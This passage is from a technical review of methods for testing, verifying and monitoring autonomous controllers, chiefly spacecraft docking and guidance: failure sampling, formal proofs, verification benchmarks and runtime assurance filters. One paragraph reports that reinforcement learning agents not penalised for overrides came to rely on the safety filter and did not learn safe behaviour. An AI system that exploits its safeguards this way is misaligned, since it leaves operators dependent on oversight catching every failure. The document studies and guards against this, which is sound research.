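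The later version of the paper, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), compares the generated failures with 1,000 real ones found by plain Monte Carlo. It draws a neighbourhood around each real failure, just large enough to include the five nearest other real failures. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated run. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated run falls into, scaled so that a good match scores about 1. If half of a system's failures are falls to the left and half are falls to the right, a method that finds only one kind can have a coverage of at most about 50%.

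The test systems included an F-16 and a simple simulated Moon lander with noisy position and angle readings. Each method had 100,000 runs for training.

| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 values) | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.65 | 88% |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
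| F-16 (1,200 values) | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.89 | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 34% |

The lander fails in 5.6 runs out of 10 million, so 100,000 plain Monte Carlo runs would have about a 5% chance of including a failure. The diffusion model found two kinds of failure, caused by steady errors in the position and angle readings that made the lander drift to one side or the other. Adaptive stress testing produced failures more often but covered few of the possible failures, because it concentrates on the most likely one.

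Wang and colleagues extended the approach to varying starting conditions, using a self-driving car that crosses an intersection with noisy measurements of another vehicle. The results depended on where the other vehicle came from. When it came from the same road, collisions were so rare that the team needed 707 million plain runs to collect 1,028 of them. The diffusion model produced a collision in 21% of its runs, with 80% coverage, while cross-entropy produced none. When the other vehicle came from the opposite side, only 0.5% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision, about six times the ordinary rate and a small gain after 90 hours of training. When it came from the west, coverage was 43%, so the generated runs missed more than half of the known failures.

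*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling both found failures in a commercial autonomous truck's software where plain Monte Carlo had found none. It then uses a statistical technique to extract the pattern of sensor noise common to the failures, which gives developers a better idea of what to repair than a list of crashes would.

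None of these diffusion results is a failure probability. To estimate one, engineers would have to calculate q(x) for every generated sequence, which is harder for a diffusion model than for a normal distribution. Calculating coverage also requires a large collection of real failures. The lander's reference set took 2 billion runs and 520 days of processor time. A team with a new spacecraft won't have such a set, so it can't measure what its sampler has missed.

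### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

The usual error margin for importance sampling depends on the failures that were sampled. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound that remains valid even if the proposal distribution misses some failures. They start with a set of initial conditions that are safe under a simplified model and examine how often those conditions turn out to be unsafe in a more realistic simulator.

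Their proposal is a mixture. A fraction α of the draws comes from a distribution s(x) that concentrates on suspected failures, and the rest come from the ordinary disturbance model:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

Because q(x) is always at least (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Let Z be the importance sampling estimate from N runs and V the sample variance of the weighted results. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

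P_fail ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

If a team repeated the whole campaign many times, drawing N new independent runs from the same q each time, the bound would be too low in at most a fraction β of the campaigns. The team must fix q before making these N runs, so the simulations used to find suspected failures don't count towards N. The bound applies to the failure probability in that simulator, averaged over p(x). It doesn't prove that any particular starting condition is safe, and it doesn't account for errors in the simulator or in p(x).

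Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on the probability of failure with a simulated quadrotor that had 12 state variables and had to keep its height within limits. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, their bound was 1.38%. The standard bound from a million plain Monte Carlo runs was 1.43%, and the true value, estimated from 100 million runs, was about 1.37%. In a simpler test, with one car braking behind another, the gap between their bound and the true value shrank at a rate close to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with close to 1/√N for the standard bound.

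Neither test involved a very rare failure, for which the last term of the formula makes the number of runs needed large. In the gust example, with failures only above 4.5, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, importance sampling needs about 5 million runs to show that the failure probability is below 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, twice its true value. Plain Monte Carlo with the standard bound would typically need about 1.8 million. Importance sampling needs fewer runs only if engineers want a much tighter bound. To get within 10% of the true value, it needs about 51 million runs, compared with 80 million for plain Monte Carlo.

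The estimate needed only 510 runs because it assumed there were no failures anywhere else. If engineers could prove that every failure lies above 4.5, no failing run from the original proposal could have a weight above 0.00004. Substituting that limit for W in the formula reduces the number of runs for the first bound from 5 million to about 200. A proof that rules out failures in most of the input space can therefore save far more simulation than a better sampling algorithm.

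### Errors in the disturbance model and the simulator

A small mistake in the tail of the disturbance model can change any of these estimates tenfold. In the gust example, suppose one run in 400 happens during a storm that doubles the standard deviation. The chance of a gust above 4.5 in a storm is 1.2%, so storms add 0.0025 × 0.012, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, to the total failure probability, which rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

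Flight records would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because storms raise the overall standard deviation by only 0.4% and a record of 100 flights has a 78% chance of including none. An ordinary error in measuring the standard deviation can have as large an effect. Even without storms, the failure probability is ten times higher if the true standard deviation is 1.13 instead of 1, and 30 measurements determine a standard deviation only to within about 13%.

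Simulator errors have similar effects. If the simulated thrusters are slightly stronger than the real ones, so that the real craft fails at 4.0 instead of 4.5, the true failure probability is nine times the estimate.

Importance sampling lets engineers check how much the disturbance model matters with little extra computation, because they can keep the same simulated runs and recalculate the weights with a different p(x). The original 510 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability for a standard deviation of 1.13, with an error of about 9%. For the storms, engineers would need new runs from a wider proposal distribution, because the original one rarely produces the largest gusts, and those it does produce would have very large weights.

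The hill-climbing car shows that a safety result may not hold outside the conditions it assumes. Other researchers had formally verified the car's neural network for a range of starting positions, provided that the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues let the starting speed vary slightly around zero, the network failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. They warn that a gap between assumed and real conditions could lead to overconfidence. Moss and colleagues likewise say that their runway result depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, and they recommend learning that distribution from flight data.

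Practitioners have similar doubts. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 studies on testing self-driving cars to 21 practitioners at one carmaker. One study used subset simulation to estimate failure probabilities in traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a realistic scenario was a key limitation. They also questioned how realistic many of the generated scenarios were and how researchers had checked the quality of their simulations. When five of the company's practitioners rated 12 open questions, validating simulators ranked third, with 4.2 out of 5.

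The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. Without one, results can be hard to compare even on nearly the same problem. Overlapping teams tested the state-dependent proposals and the diffusion model on an F-16 avoiding the ground. One test started at 578 feet with the nose 27 degrees down and had a failure probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, while the other started at 600 feet with the nose 30 degrees down and had a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. One team reported the error in its estimate and the other reported coverage, so the results don't show which of the two methods did better.

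## Proving that a controller stays safe

A thousand test runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including those too rare to find by sampling. If the proof is correct, the probability of failure in the model is zero, but this guarantee applies to the real craft only as far as the model is accurate.

### Checking every state of the decision logic

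When software switches between a limited number of modes, a model checker can visit every situation the software can get into. Suppose a docking craft has three modes: approach, retreat and docked. Its latches are open or closed, and an abort message from the crew may or may not be waiting. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or states. The craft starts in approach mode with open latches and no message, and follows four rules:

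1. During approach, the crew can send an abort message.
2. During approach, the latches can close.
3. If the latches are closed during approach, the software can switch to docked.
4. If a message is waiting during approach, the software can delete it and switch to retreat.

The craft must never retreat with its latches closed, because the thrusters would pull on the station. The checker applies every possible rule to every state it finds:

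| Step | New states (mode, latches, message) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Approach, open, none |
| 1 | Approach, open, waiting; approach, closed, none |
| 2 | Approach, closed, waiting; retreat, open, none; docked, closed, none |
| 3 | Docked, closed, waiting; retreat, closed, none |

The last state breaks the requirement. It arises when the crew sends an abort, the latches close, and the software acts on the message before it registers that they have closed. Tests could easily miss this sequence, as they missed the Remote Agent deadlock, but the checker finds it however unlikely it is. Adding "and the latches are open" to rule 4 removes the fault.

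Bounded model checking checks only k steps ahead, so with k = 2 it would have missed the fault. A related method, k-induction, also shows that any k safe steps in a row lead to another safe step, wherever they start. For the corrected software, k = 1 is enough, because no rule leads from a safe state to the forbidden one. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used k-induction to prove that a small neural network would eventually bring a simulated spacecraft to its docking point.

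Every extra on/off variable doubles the number of possible states, so 30 fault flags give about a billion states. The result also holds only if the rules match the real system. For example, rule 2 assumes that latches cannot snap shut just after a retreat begins. If real latches can, the forbidden state is possible again.

### Following a whole range of positions

Distance and speed vary continuously, so no program can list every state. Reachability analysis instead calculates a set that contains all the states the craft could reach. If that set contains no unsafe states, the craft is safe in the model.

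Suppose a craft updates its speed every 10 seconds, according to its distance from the station:

new distance = distance − 10 × speed

new speed = 0.02 × distance

It starts between 48 and 52 metres away, moving at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. After one 10-second step, the distance is between 48 − 11 = 37 and 52 − 9 = 43 metres, and the new speed is between 0.96 and 1.04 metres per second. After a second step, the distance is between 37 − 10.4 = 26.6 and 43 − 9.6 = 33.4 metres.

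That second range is too wide. It combines the largest distance, which comes from starting at 52 metres, with the lowest speed, which comes from starting at 48. Substituting the first step into the second gives 0.8 × starting distance − 10 × starting speed, and a true range of 27.4 to 32.6 metres. The error grows with each step:

| Time | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 37 to 43 m | 37 to 43 m |
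| 20 s | 26.6 to 33.4 m | 27.4 to 32.6 m |
| 100 s | −9.8 to 14.4 m | 2.1 to 2.5 m |

A negative distance means a collision, so after 100 seconds the interval method cannot prove that the craft is safe, even though it is. Such over-approximation causes false alarms but never misses a failure that the model contains.

One remedy is to keep the formula in terms of the starting values, as in the substitution above. Another is to split the starting region into smaller boxes. Dividing both starting ranges into ten gives 100 boxes, and the interval method can then prove that none of them leads to a collision within 100 seconds. With 12 variables, however, dividing each range into ten would give a trillion boxes.

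### Bounding a neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. A common kind, the ReLU, calculates a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, a speed error between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

A = max(0, x), B = max(0, −x), thrust = A + B

Suppose the thrust must stay below 1.5. A layer-by-layer analysis finds that neurons A and B each output between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the thrust between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The thrust actually never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never both active.

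Straight-line bounds account for this. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so A is at most (x + 1)/2 and B is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that the thrust is at most 1, as required.

In larger networks the lines are often still too loose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual next step, branch and bound. The verifier splits an input range, or treats a neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and bounds each part again. In the example, if x is positive, then B is zero and the thrust is exactly x.

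A network with 40 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers can rule out many at once, but exact verification of such networks is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. It is as hard as any problem in that class because a network can imitate a logic formula. If inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true, 1 − x means "not x", and

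1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for all m clauses of a formula gives m only if every clause is true. Extra neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always tell whether the total can reach m would therefore also tell whether the formula can be satisfied. No polynomial-time method can do this for every formula unless P = NP. That is a limit on the worst case, and a particular controller may be easy to verify.

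The closed loop is even harder to verify. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out that no algorithm can always determine exact reachability for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion and discrete modes.

### The unsolved docking benchmark

ARCH-COMP, the competition that compares falsification tools, also has a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows the results of three of them on robots and spacecraft, from the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026).

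| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking (4) | Not proved; 95 s | No result listed | Not proved; 7 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height (12) | Proved; 33 s | Proved; 58 min | Not proved; 10 s |
| Rotating body avoids unsafe states (6) | Proved; 5 s | Proved; 3 s | Proved; 7 s |
| Robot avoids obstacle, ordinary training (4) | Proved; 412 s | Proved; 135 s | Not proved |
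| Robot avoids obstacle, robust training (4) | Proved; 2 s | Proved; 22 s | Proved; 8 s |
| Cart balances a pole (4) | Proved for a smaller starting region; 227 s | Not proved; 6 s | No result listed |

"Proved" here means guaranteed for every starting state in the model. The fourth tool, immrax, has no listed docking result. It also models the network as updating its commands continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable with the other tools' results.

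Training strongly affects how quickly a controller can be verified. In the two obstacle rows, CORA verified the second network, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first. A large starting region made the quadrotor harder to verify. CROWN-Reach cut the region into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

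In the docking benchmark, a 12-kilogram craft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target along each of two axes. Its network has two layers of 256 neurons and updates the thrust once a second. For 40 seconds, the craft must obey the limit

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

in metres and seconds. Simulations suggest that it does. But CORA's reachable set grew out of control, and JuliaReach could prove safety only for half the range of starting velocities along each axis. Sasaki and colleagues blame the non-linear speed limit, which is unlike any other requirement in the competition.

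The starting region also leaves very little margin. At the region's nearest corner, the craft is 99 metres away and can start at up to 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. An over-approximation of 0.008 metres per second there is enough to make the proof fail. Halving the velocity range makes the smallest starting margin nearly 30 times larger.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools, including their own new one, on the 2025 versions of these problems, after replacing continuous motion with fixed time steps. Their tool solved 10 of 12 problems, more than any other, but none of the six could verify the docking craft or the quadrotor.

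### Docking controllers that researchers have verified

Researchers have proved the safety of other docking networks by designing them for verification. A team from Stanford and several partners did so in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). They avoided following the craft through time by training a second network, V, that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

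- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε at the next step.

A craft that starts at or below β therefore never reaches α. Since V cannot fall forever, the craft must eventually reach the goal. A verifier only has to check single steps. Whenever it finds a violation, the program adds similar states to the training data, retrains both networks and tries again.

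In 4,000 simulated approaches, an early network with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but obeyed the speed limit only 30% of the time. With a single certificate, the team could verify starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A chain of five small controllers, each handing over to the next, extended this to 11 metres and took about 5.7 hours to train and verify.

This guarantee holds only at the control steps, and it gives no useful time limit. The team used ε = 10⁻⁷, so if V could fall by 1 in total, the proof would allow up to 10 million steps.

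In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues verified three controllers from a starting region larger than the competition's until the craft had docked, which took more than 850 steps. Their guarantee also covers the motion between steps. Verification took 15 to 65 minutes per controller, including repairs.

The controllers divide the possible states into cells and give a single command in each, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate the network. When a reachable set touches an unsafe state, the program searches for a safer command in that cell. If no command there can prevent the violation, as when a car can no longer brake in time, the program goes back a step and tries changing the command at that point. One docking controller needed no changes. Another broke the safety rule in 24% of simulated runs, but could be verified after 3,309 cells were changed, less than 0.001% of the total.

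The same method's verifier found a possible violation at the third step for a simulated car that had completed 1,000 runs without a failure. The program changed 39 cells in the controller to remove it. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the original car had a rare fault or the reachable set was too wide. Their method needs a controller built from such cells, so the competition's own docking network remains unverified.

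### Taylor series instead of samples

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) approximates the outcome of a flight by a polynomial in the starting position. Polynomials are easy to bound. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, then 3 + 2x − x² must lie between 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The true range is 0 to 4, so the bound is valid but loose. The method splits the starting region wherever the polynomial seems too inaccurate.

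They first tested a network that steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous over more than three hours. At the closest approach, the errors in position and speed had to satisfy

½ × [(position error / 5 m)² + (speed error / 0.01 m/s)²] ≤ 1

The method divided the starting region into 35 parts and assessed 30 of them, covering 92.2% of the area, as safe. The 92.2% is a share of the starting positions, not a probability of success. A different network did badly on a 1,114-day flight to Mars, where a tiny error in some directions put the craft in a part of the starting region where its arrival speed could exceed the limit.

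The 2026 results are approximations, so they fall short of the "validated safety certificate" that ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes as the output of this approach. A polynomial leaves out higher-order terms, and Evans and Armellin estimate the size of those terms by fitting a curve to the sizes of the lower-order ones. If the sizes up to fourth order are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the curve predicts 0.001 for the fifth, but the true value could be larger. The method still examines the space between samples, which Monte Carlo simulation does not.

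### Small systems and short horizons

Hobbs and colleagues argue that formal methods for neural networks work only for small state spaces and short time horizons, and are therefore impractical for complex spacecraft control. The current results support the first half of this better than the second:

| Result | State variables | Horizon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | Guarantee |
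| JuliaReach, docking | 4 | 40 seconds | Guarantee for half the velocity range along each axis |
| Mandal and colleagues, docking | 4 | Until docked | Guarantee at control steps |
| Kresse and colleagues, docking | 4 | Until docked, over 850 steps | Guarantee |
| Evans and Armellin, rendezvous | 4 | Up to 4 hours | Approximation |
| Evans and Armellin, Mars transfer | 7 | Over 3 years | Approximation |

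Safety can now be proved over a long horizon for a four-variable system with a suitable controller. Network size may not be the main obstacle either. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks trained for such control usually have two to six layers of 32 to 512 neurons, and that current tools can handle the smaller ones. It is harder to prove safety for many state variables, a wide starting region and a long flight all at once. A real docking craft moves in three dimensions and rotates, which takes at least 12 variables to describe, not counting fuel, sensors or faults. None of these guarantees covers a system of that size for a whole mission. In an earlier review, Hobbs and colleagues called the Stanford proof state of the art but noted its simple dynamics and few inputs and commands.

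### Where a proof can stop applying

The docking proofs assume the controller receives the craft's true position and speed. If the distance sensor in the interval example freezes at 50 metres, the controller keeps commanding 1 metre per second and the craft hits the station 50 seconds later. The proof is correct, but its model doesn't include a frozen sensor. Engineers can account for ordinary sensor noise by widening the sets, but a faulty reading may be wrong by far more than any reasonable allowance. DART's velocity reading was off by 0.6 metres per second, which is more than the benchmark's speed limit at 99 metres.

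Proofs also need a limit on disturbances, and the docking benchmark's equations include no disturbances. Suppose a proof allows for disturbances up to four standard deviations, and the real ones follow a normal distribution. Each step then has a 0.006% chance of exceeding the limit, and the chance that this happens at least once in 850 independent steps is about 5%. Those runs may still end safely, but the proof doesn't cover them. Extending the limit to six standard deviations reduces the share of runs not covered to about two in a million, if disturbances that large still follow the normal distribution. A stuck thruster is a different kind of event and needs its own model.

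A flight computer that rounds differently from the verifier could invalidate a proof with tiny margins. The Stanford certificate has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, which is less than the gap of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ between neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1. Kresse and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their controllers are logic circuits, which the verifier can represent exactly.

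Changing how often a controller updates its commands can reverse a verification result, even without a fault. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum within its permitted range on time if it updated its commands every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax found a starting position from which the same network missed the deadline.

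## Monitoring and overriding autonomy during operation

Engineers can limit the harm a spacecraft controller does by checking its commands in flight, which is useful because nobody has yet proved that a full-size controller will stay safe for a whole mission. Runtime assurance (RTA) puts a simple, trusted program between the controller and the thrusters or motors. This program passes safe commands through and replaces or corrects the rest.

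The trusted program can be far simpler than the controller because its task is easier. The docking network that the verification tools failed to verify in 2026 has to choose a good thrust in every situation, and it has 65,536 connections between its two layers alone. A monitor only has to calculate whether the craft can still stop in time, which takes one formula and two measurements. If engineers prove that the monitor intervenes early enough and that its response is safe, the craft is safe in their model whatever the network does. They can also retrain the network without repeating the proof.

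*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes a runtime monitor for small satellites and describes runtime checking as a complement to model checking for systems too large to verify fully in advance. A monitor checks only the run in progress, whereas a model checker has to cover every possible run. But a monitor detects a problem only when it is about to happen, so it has to detect the problem early enough to leave time for a response.

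### Switching to a backup

The Simplex design pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted backup. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the rule is

command = desired command, if the predicted path stays in the safe set; backup command, otherwise

The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can keep the craft safe. Suppose a craft is 50 metres from its target and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 0.01), so the highest safe closing speed is

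v = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 m/s

The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose the craft is closing at 0.95 m/s, the controller commands full forward thrust, and the monitor checks every ten seconds. The present speed is safe, but after ten seconds of thrust the craft would be 40 metres from the target and closing at 1.05 m/s. Even with full braking from that point, it would hit the target at 0.55 m/s. The monitor therefore has to reject the command now and brake.

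Most spacecraft have a safe mode, which is a rudimentary form of the same design. When a reading stays outside its limits for too long, fault protection stops the planned activities and switches off nonessential equipment. It then turns the solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna so that ground controllers can make contact, and waits. This protects the spacecraft but ends whatever it was doing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such recovery responses from "reversionary" ones, which hand control to a simpler program that can finish the mission.

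The backup needs an accurate model more than the main controller does. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) applies this idea in a method for robots that certifies only a recovery mode. The main controller can act freely as long as a certified switch to that mode remains possible.

### Correcting the command

A filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Engineers first write a function h of the craft's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. At each update, the filter finds the command u closest to the desired one:

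minimise |u − u_desired|², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly while the craft is far from danger, but does not let it fall at all at the edge of the safe region. h is a control barrier function if some available command always meets the condition.

For the braking craft, a suitable choice is h = 0.02d − v², where d is the distance and v the closing speed. Let u be the acceleration towards the target, between −0.01 and 0.01 m/s², and let α(h) = 0.05h. Since d falls at rate v, and v rises at rate u,

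dh/dt = −0.02v − 2vu, so the condition becomes u ≤ 0.025h/v − 0.01

This is what happens at 50 metres if the controller always asks for full forward thrust:

| Closing speed (m/s) | h | Highest u allowed by the condition | Command sent to the thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0275 | 0.01 (unchanged) |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.0047 | −0.0047 (about half braking) |
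| 1.0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 (full braking) |

The condition never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero, so the thrusters can always satisfy it. It also limits the fall in h to 5% of its current value per second, so h can approach zero but never drop below it. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter would not change the controller's commands until about 0.96 m/s and would then brake more abruptly.

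Engineers must choose h carefully. If they used only the distance to the target, h would be positive a metre away at any speed. Its rate of change, −v, would not depend on the thrust, so the filter could not immediately change it by adjusting the thrust.

Filters can combine many constraints in one calculation, while switching designs usually handle one or a few and tend to intervene earlier than necessary. But a filter needs access to low-level commands. If a controller only issues waypoints, as the network on the 2026 CubeSat did, engineers have to switch controllers or alter the requested target.

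When a constraint has no convenient formula, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check whether it ends safely. This takes more computation, but engineers don't have to describe the whole safe set in advance.

### Fighter jets and robot arms

The best-known RTA system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the pull-up would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats Auto GCAS as the same architecture with a human as the main controller.

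In May 2016 an F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the diving aircraft up. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the count has since passed ten aircraft. These saves are strong evidence that an automatic override can work in real emergencies, but estimating its failure rate also requires counting the crashes it should have prevented but didn't. Auto GCAS can also rely on climbing, which is nearly always safe, while many spacecraft have no comparably safe fallback.

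Robot arms that share a workspace with people often use speed-and-separation monitoring, in which a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and a safety controller slows or stops the arm. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres. With 0.1 metres added for sensor error, the controller has to trigger the stop when the person is about 1 metre away.

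If the arm first slows to 0.5 m/s and can then stop in 0.15 seconds, the required distance shrinks to about 0.6 metres. Slowing down in stages therefore lets the arm keep working closer to people.

The checks must also be fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a Simplex design with several backup controllers on a path-following task. The design kept the sideways error below the 1-metre limit, and the extra calculation took an average of 0.028 milliseconds out of a 50-millisecond control period. Engineers have to plan for the worst case, however, and the slowest calculation took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average but still within the control period.

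### The STARS programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme developed RTA for satellites that inspect or dock with others. Hobbs and colleagues report a system that enforces 14 constraints at once. They describe 11 kinds, some of which presumably count more than once:

- Motion: avoid collisions, slow down near the target, stay within range, limit speed and rotation, and stay on a path that remains safe if the thrusters fail.
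- Pointing: keep sensitive instruments away from the Sun and keep the antenna usable.
- Resources: limit temperature and fuel use, and keep the battery charged.

A barrier-function filter handles most of the constraints. A separate switch covers those that don't fit that form, such as the limit on total fuel use.

In timing tests by Dunlap and colleagues, most of this programme's RTA versions finished in well under 2 milliseconds, but one filter was still calculating after 60 seconds. Another STARS study found that five or six iterations of an optimisation solver gave nearly the best command, so capping the iterations may avoid such delays. The filters also ran faster when the main controller's commands were already safe.

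In a laboratory test at Georgia Tech, a person with a joystick stood in for the untrusted controller and moved a platform that could tilt and turn. The run time assurance (RTA) system kept the platform's simulated sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone. The team also ran the networks and filters on drones that imitated satellites. All the tests were in simulation or on the ground, and the paper gives no failure rate for the combined system.

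A runtime assurance (RTA) filter can keep a network safe while it learns by trial and error, but the network may come to depend on the filter. In the STARS experiments, agents that were not penalised for being overridden relied on the RTA to take over in risky states and did not learn the safe behaviour. Penalising the agent for each intervention counteracts this.

Suppose a neural network controller heads into danger once in 1,000 runs, and the runtime assurance (RTA) system that can override it misses one danger in 1,000. If those events are independent, the chance of an accident is one in a million per run. If the controller instead heads into danger every run and relies on the RTA to stop it, the chance is one in 1,000. Engineers should therefore also test the controller with the RTA switched off, at least in simulation.

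### The CubeSat's watchdog

The neural network that controlled a CubeSat's orientation in 2026 flew with two safety systems, guardrails (another name for RTA) and a "watchdog" that predicted how well the network would perform. AFRL announced the flight in July, and Hobbs and colleagues published the technical results in October. Neither account refers to the other, but they almost certainly describe the same flight, because both describe a network trained by reinforcement learning that controlled a CubeSat's orientation with the same two safety systems, and the paper traces the network to STARS research.

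The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model. Before the flight, the team used simulations to fit the model to the relationship between activity inside the network and success in meeting the pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. In flight, BetterNet used the network's activity to calculate the chance of meeting both requirements and to score how unfamiliar the situation was.

The predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the watchdog gave nearly six minutes' warning.

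This result is promising, but it comes from a single event. Turning away from the Sun was correct, so a system that had switched to a backup at 900 seconds might have removed a controller that was working properly. The Sun's path is also predictable, and a simple calculation of its angle might have given the same warning. Because the unfamiliarity score stayed low, the flight didn't test whether BetterNet would detect conditions outside its simulations.

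Both safety systems ran in shadow mode, so the flight did not test intervention. Hobbs and colleagues leave the analysis of the guardrails to future work.

Aerospace America reports that in an earlier demonstration on images from the Slingshot-1 satellite, BetterNet caught nine out of ten bad estimates of an object's position and orientation. That rate is useful only alongside a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that rejected every estimate would catch all the bad ones.

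### Wrong estimates and unknown damage

An RTA system can only be as accurate as its information. If the distance sensor in the braking example reads 50 metres when the true distance is 40, the monitor will permit 1 m/s, and the craft will hit its target at 0.45 m/s despite full braking. If the reading is right but the thrusters have lost half their strength, the craft will hit at 0.71 m/s.

Engineers can allow for sensor errors if they know the maximum size. If the sensor may read up to 10 metres too far, the monitor subtracts 10 metres from the reading and permits a speed of only 0.89 m/s. The STARS team has also developed barrier functions that allow for any disturbance up to a set limit. Neither method accounts for an undetected thruster failure.

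Caltech's s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree Search) makes a damaged spacecraft test itself. Ragan (2025), in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, describes the procedure:

1. The program starts with a list of possible faults and keeps a separate estimate of the craft's motion for each, weighted by the fault's probability.
2. It simulates many short sequences of test manoeuvres and the sensor readings that might follow.
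3. It looks for the sequence that would best distinguish the faults while keeping the craft safe with at least 90% probability at every step.
4. It carries out the first manoeuvre, updates the probabilities and plans again.

Suppose a thruster is equally likely to be dead or healthy, and the program commands it to fire. The sensors would show no movement 95% of the time if it is dead and 10% of the time if it is healthy. If they show no movement, the probability that the thruster is dead rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

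The program checks safety by comparing the average margin from an obstacle, μ, with its standard deviation, σ. With plenty of samples, the test is σ²/μ² ≤ 0.1, which ensures 90% safety for any distribution. The test is cautious enough to reject a margin averaging 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, although the chance of a collision would be only about 0.1% under a normal distribution.

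The scoring also puts safety before diagnosis. When planning K steps ahead, each safe step earns between K/(K + 1) and 1 point, depending on how much it reveals, and an unsafe step earns nothing. Over four steps, a safe plan earns at least 3.2 points and a plan with one unsafe step earns at most 3.

Ragan tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats over a flat floor on air bearings. The robot, with both braking thrusters disabled, was heading for a model comet. It identified the failure, turned around and avoided the comet. The onboard computer had 0.78 seconds per step, enough to simulate about 85 possible futures.

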